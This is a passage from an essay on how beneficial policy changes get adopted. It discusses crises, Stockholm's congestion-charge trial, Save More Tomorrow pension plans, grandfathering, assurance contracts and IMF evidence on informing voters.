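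An emergency that makes it easier for a government to pass good reforms also makes it easier to pass bad ones. In June 1930, early in the Great Depression, the United States raised tariffs on many imports, although more than a thousand economists had urged the president to veto the bill. Other countries retaliated. In 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, from their homes and into camps, for which Congress apologised in 1988.

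Legislators have less time to examine proposals in an emergency, and governments can attach unrelated measures to the ones people urgently want. Rodrik described how reformers did this during very high inflation by combining trade reform with measures to stabilise prices. People who would have opposed freer trade by itself accepted the package. A government could use the same method to pass a subsidy for its political allies.

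The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government took on new powers in each national emergency and never gave all of them back. A crisis measure that survives becomes the new status quo, and the forces that protected the old arrangement begin to protect it. Some New York tenants still live under rent control that began as a wartime measure in 1943.

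## What helps a beneficial change get adopted without a crisis?

A remedy works only if it removes the obstacle holding the change back. A trial lasting a few months may win over drivers who doubt that a road charge will shorten their journeys, but a trial will not persuade anyone to pay for a campaign that they expect others to fund. Voters and large groups also need different methods from organisations, where managers can pay the workers who would lose, as in Sialkot, or build the new method into something staff already do, as the American cities did with their existing letters.

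### Trying the change before deciding

Economists had long recommended charging drivers to enter central Stockholm at busy times. A driver who joins a queue delays everyone behind, but has no reason to consider that delay when deciding whether to drive. Journeys on the main roads to the centre took about three times as long as they did when the roads were empty, but a charge had little public or political support.

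*The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the charge came about through a political bargain. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised not to introduce tolls in the next term. The Social Democrats then needed the Green Party's support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum, but the politicians scheduled it for after the trial.

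From January to July 2006, drivers paid 10 to 20 kronor (about €1 to €2) each time they crossed a ring around the inner city on a weekday between 6:30 and 18:30. Traffic across the ring fell by about 22% compared with 2005. On the main roads, delays fell by a third in the morning rush hour and by half in the afternoon. Researchers found no measurable harm to shops and no rise in traffic on the roads around the city's outskirts. When the trial ended, most of the traffic came back.

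| Date | State of the charge | Support for a permanent charge |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | Planned | 43% |
| Just before the trial | About to start | 34% |
| During the trial | In force | 53% |
| Referendum, September 2006 | Switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | In force again | 65% |
| Late 2013 | In force | 72% |

Only the city's referendum counted. Some surrounding towns also held votes, but only towns where polls already showed a majority against the charge. Across all of these referendums, most people voted against it. A centre-right coalition that had opposed the charge won power in the same month, kept its promise to respect the city's vote, and brought the charge back in August 2007. Up to 2013, traffic stayed 18% to 22% below its 2005 level.

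### Why people in Stockholm changed their minds

The simplest explanation is that people saw the charge work. *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) calls the visible improvement in travel times pivotal. Drivers also seem to have found it easy to adapt. Eliasson compared surveys with traffic counts and found that travellers themselves had not noticed about three-quarters of the fall in car trips.

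Self-interest explains who liked Stockholm's congestion charge more, but little of why opinion shifted. People who often paid the charge always supported it least, yet their support rose from a low of 15% to 53% by 2011. Support among people without a car also fell before the trial and rose afterwards. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (2014) reports that self-interest and beliefs about whether the charge worked explain only a minor part of the change.

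Another possibility is that status-quo bias favoured the charge once it was in force. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) examines Gothenburg, which introduced a charge in 2013. It concludes that status-quo bias was the main reason opinion there improved, and that none of the improvement came from benefits being larger than people had expected.

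Under Samuelson and Zeckhauser's rule, an option gains 17 percentage points when it goes from alternative to status quo. Support for Stockholm's congestion charge rose by a similar amount, 19 points, once the trial started, though the match may be luck. The rule can't account for the further 19 points that the charge gained by 2013. The charge was also switched off on the day of the referendum, so people who simply favoured whatever was in force that day should have voted no.

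The later gains may have come more from politics. The new government set the revenue aside for a bypass, which Eliasson thinks reassured motorists that the charge was not an attack on driving. By then every party had accepted the charge in some form, so nobody was campaigning to abolish it.

Laboratory votes also show that a trial can change minds. In *The impact of trial runs on the acceptability of environmental taxes* (Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, 2014), participants traded in a market where trades had side effects on others, and voted on taxes that would have left them better off. Many opposed the taxes at first, but a trial run could overcome their aversion. An earlier version, *The Impact of Trial Runs on the Acceptability of Pigouvian Taxes* (Cherry, 2011), found that trying one tax did not make people more willing to accept another that was equivalent in theory. Participants apparently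 got used to, or learned about, only the tax they had tried. If voters are similar, a city that wins them over to a road charge should not expect them to welcome a tax on heating fuel.

### When voters still say no

Two British cities voted on congestion charges without holding a trial first. In February 2005, 74% of voters in Edinburgh rejected a charge of £2 a day. In December 2008, 79% in Greater Manchester rejected a rush-hour charge, despite the nearly £3 billion of transport investment that would have come with it. Stockholm's voters would probably also have rejected a charge just before their trial. But a 19-point gain like Stockholm's would have raised support to only 45% in Edinburgh and 40% in Manchester, so a trial might not have been enough to win either vote.

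Experience with a road charge does not always win it majority support. Lyon charged drivers for a short time in 1997 and gave up because the public disliked it so much. Opinion in Gothenburg was still about evenly divided after a year of charging, Maria Börjesson told KTH, Stockholm's technical university. In September 2014, 57% of Gothenburg's voters opposed the charge in an advisory referendum, and the council kept it anyway. Gothenburg had less congestion than Stockholm before the charge, so drivers had less improvement to notice.

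People learn most from a trial when its effects appear quickly. In Stockholm, drivers could change their route or take a train on the first morning. Textile workers would learn much less from a one-year tariff cut, because few of them would pay for retraining if the tariff might return. Somebody must also be able to start the trial when most voters oppose it. In Stockholm, a small party could insist on the trial only because a larger party needed its votes.

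### Agreeing now to change later

People who would refuse to make a sacrifice today may commit now to making it next year. *Save More Tomorrow* (Thaler and Benartzi, 2004) describes a plan that uses this tendency to help employees save for retirement. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay rise into a pension, and they can leave the plan at any time.

The first trial was in 1998 at a manufacturing company, where an adviser met 286 employees. The adviser suggested saving more immediately, usually by up to five percentage points of pay, and 79 agreed. The adviser then offered the other 207 a plan that would raise their contributions by three percentage points with each pay rise, and 162 (78%) joined. Over 40 months and four pay rises, their average contribution grew from 3.5% of pay to 13.6%, and 80% of them were still in the plan at the end. Among the employees who had agreed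 to save more immediately, the average went from 4.4% to 8.8%.

The plan weakens two of the obstacles that hold individuals back. If an employee who earns $4,000 a month raises her pension contribution by three percentage points today, her take-home pay falls by $120 before tax, and she feels this as a loss. If she waits for a 3.5% pay rise, about $124 of the extra $140 goes into her pension and her take-home pay still rises by $16, although inflation may leave her able to buy less.

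Letting people agree now to start saving later also helps with present bias. Suppose a worker must give up $100 of spending for a pension worth $110 to her, and she counts everything after today at 80% of its value. Saving now means giving up $100 for something that feels like $88, so she refuses. If she agrees to start next year, the sacrifice feels like $80 and the pension still feels like $88, so she accepts. Once she has joined, inertia keeps her saving.

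Thaler and Benartzi did not assign employees to the plan at random, and some would have saved more anyway. The high take-up probably also depended on the personal meeting. Choi and colleagues cite take-up of about 25% when employees have to sign up for such increases. When firms made the increases automatic, the long-run gain in saving was only about 0.2% of income.

Legislators can use the same method by passing a law that takes effect later, as Sweden's parliament did four years before the country switched to driving on the right. The delay gives people time to prepare, but opponents can also use that time to repeal the law.

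### Exempting current holders and phasing in

Another way to avoid a loss is "grandfathering", which lets people who already have a benefit keep it and applies the new rule only to newcomers. This removes a strong reason to object, since newcomers have nothing to give up yet and often don't know the rule will affect them.

Stockholm's congestion charge at first exempted cars that could run on fuels such as ethanol, and their share of all cars rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, partly because of the exemption. The government ended it for cars sold from 2009 but let existing owners keep it until 2012. By then, 6% to 8% of the traffic across the toll ring was exempt. When these drivers had to pay, they cut their trips by about a fifth, as other drivers had, and total traffic fell by a further 1.2% to 1.6%. The city delayed that reduction to avoid a dispute with people who had bought their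 cars in good faith, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

An exemption does much more harm when it gives people a reason to keep something harmful. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set strict limits for new power plants but exempted most old ones. Suppose an old plant costs $30 million a year to run, while a cleaner replacement would cost $33 million a year, including $5 million for pollution controls. The owner will keep the old plant. If the old plant also had to meet the limits, at an extra cost of $8 million a year, the owner would replace it. With no new rule at all, the owner would also replace it, because a replacement without controls would cost only $28 million a year. The exemption can therefore keep the dirtiest plants open longer than if there were no rule.

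Grandfathering can also leave out the people who most need the change. At the nine firms that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic pension features applied only to new employees. Existing employees didn't have to accept any change, but those who had gone without a pension for years got no help.

Phasing in a reform spreads the losses over time. In 1983 the US Congress raised the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67, but only for people aged about 45 or younger, and the last step takes effect in 2027. The pension fund was months from running out of money, so Congress was not acting in calm times. Workers had decades to adjust, but the government had to wait just as long for most of the savings. If a reform is worth $100 million a year and a government introduces it in ten equal yearly steps, the country gains $550 million in the first decade instead of $1 billion.

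When people need to switch together, as the clinics did with their new records system, phasing the change in can make it fail, because the first groups to switch would want to go back.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

An "assurance contract" is a promise that takes effect only if enough other people make it too. Each clinic could sign a pledge to switch systems on 1 March if at least 75% of clinics sign. If too few sign, nobody switches and every clinic keeps its current benefit of 6. If exactly 75% sign, each signer gets 6.5 from the new system, while a clinic that stays on the old one gets 1.5. A clinic that prefers the new system therefore cannot lose by signing.

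Signing is safe only if the threshold is above 70%, where the new system's benefit passes 6. At 44%, clinics would have no reason to go back, but each would get only about 3.4, much less than before. A threshold of 100% would also be safe, but one stubborn clinic could then block the change.

Free riding is harder to overcome. In the town that could save each household $60 a year on refuse collection, somebody had to do $2,000 worth of work first. Suppose an organiser asks every household in the town to pledge $10 and collects the money only if at least 200 do. A household no longer risks paying for a proposal that never gets written. But it may still hope that 200 others will pledge. Counting one year's savings, it gains by pledging only if:

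chance that its pledge is decisive × $60 > chance that the target is met × $10

A household's pledge must therefore be decisive in at least one in six of the cases where the drive succeeds. A household can see that its pledge would be decisive when 199 are already in, but it may decide that pledging is pointless when there are only three.

In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed that the organiser also promise everyone who pledges a bonus, say $5, if the drive fails. Households that expect failure then have a reason to pledge, because they expect to receive the $5, and the drive may succeed after all. The organiser has to be able to pay the bonuses, and would owe $995 if the drive stopped at 199 pledges.

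Experiments support both ideas. In 1989 Mark Isaac, David Schmidtz and James Walker found that groups did better at reaching a funding target when players got their money back after a failure. Some groups still failed because players gave too little and hoped others would make up the difference. In 2021 Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas reported that refund bonuses could raise the success rate by half or more. But these were small laboratory groups, and a nationwide campaign would first have to tell millions of people about the offer.

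Pledges to act are harder to enforce than pledges of money. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire within five years of 20,000 people signing. It reached that number in 2016, but most signers did not move in time.

### Information and consultation

Some voters oppose a reform because they are mistaken about what it would do. To investigate this, Albrizio, Balima and colleagues (2024) surveyed 12,600 people in six countries for a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook*. They asked people in Mexico, Morocco and South Africa about letting private firms compete to supply electricity and telecommunications, and people in Canada, Italy and the United Kingdom about helping immigrants into work, for instance through language courses.

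Age, income and other personal circumstances explained only 6% of the differences in support for competition and 11% for the immigration policies, while what people knew or believed about the policies' effects explained 37% and more than 50%, respectively. Not all of these beliefs were mistaken, and some may have resulted from people's opinions of the policies. Börjesson describes a loop with road charges, where people who like the charge are more inclined to believe it works, and vice versa.

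The experiment within the survey is better evidence. Albrizio and colleagues gave some people, chosen at random, information before asking for their views.

| Reform | Information given | Rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in electricity | Current cost, quality and access | 4.5 points |
| Competition in electricity and telecommunications | The same, plus results of reform in other countries | 16 points |
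| Help for immigrant workers | Effects on jobs, public finances and crime | 9 points |
| Help for immigrant workers | The same, plus an explanation of how the effects arise | 10.5 points |

Giving people fuller information raised support for competition from 41% to 57%. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, because opponents would supply their own information.

More than half of the reasons opponents gave for rejecting competition were worries about society, such as whether poor households could still afford electricity, while 22% were worries about themselves. Depending on their concern, 50% to 80% said they would support the reform if the government dealt with it, for example by setting up an independent regulator. Saying this in a survey didn't commit them to anything, and those who remained opposed mostly distrusted the people who would carry out the reform. In 2010,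 Iran's government got around such distrust by paying compensation into people's bank accounts before it cut subsidies. People could see the money but couldn't withdraw it until the cuts began.

Albrizio and colleagues compiled reform attempts in 76 countries from 1996 to 2023. Proposals were more than six percentage points more likely to take effect when governments consulted people or offered measures to soften the losses. These strategies predicted success better than the state of the economy. But governments may consult more readily when they already expect agreement, and Albrizio and colleagues accept that their data cannot show cause and effect.

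Albrizio and colleagues studied 11 country cases of reform to laws that protect employees from dismissal. Danish governments negotiated changes with unions and employers, often tested new measures in pilot projects first, and continued in stages for two decades. France's government passed a law in 2016 without negotiating first and faced protests. Bolivia and Georgia pushed through many reforms at once and later reversed some of them. Albrizio and colleagues conclude that a crisis was neither necessary nor sufficient for reform. Still, Denmark, Germany and France all acted after high unemployment, so these cases provide little evidence about reform when nothing seems wrong.

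*Who's afraid of the grassroots?* (2024), by the Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, accuses the IMF of treating opponents of reform as victims of prejudice and misinformation when they may be defending their own interests. It also criticises the IMF for assuming that its policies do good or at least no harm. The first criticism is partly unfair, because Albrizio and colleagues say that resistance can reflect justified concerns about badly designed reforms. The second is stronger, because their experiment shows that favourable evidence makes a reform more popular, not that the reform is right for Morocco or Mexico. A summary of privatisations that had gone badly might have moved opinion just as far the other way.

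### Keeping a way back

All these methods can help a bad change as easily as a good one. The ten firms that wanted to stop the €20 reform could use an assurance contract to fund their lobbying, with each promising €200,000 if the other nine do the same. An employer could use future pay rises to steer staff into a pension fund with high fees. A government could phase in a harmful tariff so gradually that nobody found it worth protesting in any one year.

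Popularity after a trial is weak evidence that a change was worth making. If status-quo bias produced much of the shift in opinion in Stockholm, people might also have warmed to a charge that did nothing for traffic. Stockholm had better evidence because politicians had set a target beforehand, a 10% to 15% cut in traffic, and researchers produced almost 30 reports on the results. The charge also ended automatically on 31 July. If it had continued until somebody abolished it, a failed charge might have survived through inertia.

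If the expiry date comes too soon, people will not make the investments they need to benefit from the change. The textile workers, for example, would not retrain, and reviewers would find few of the benefits they were supposed to measure. A first review after four or five years would give the workers time to recover the cost of retraining and still let voters end a failed reform.
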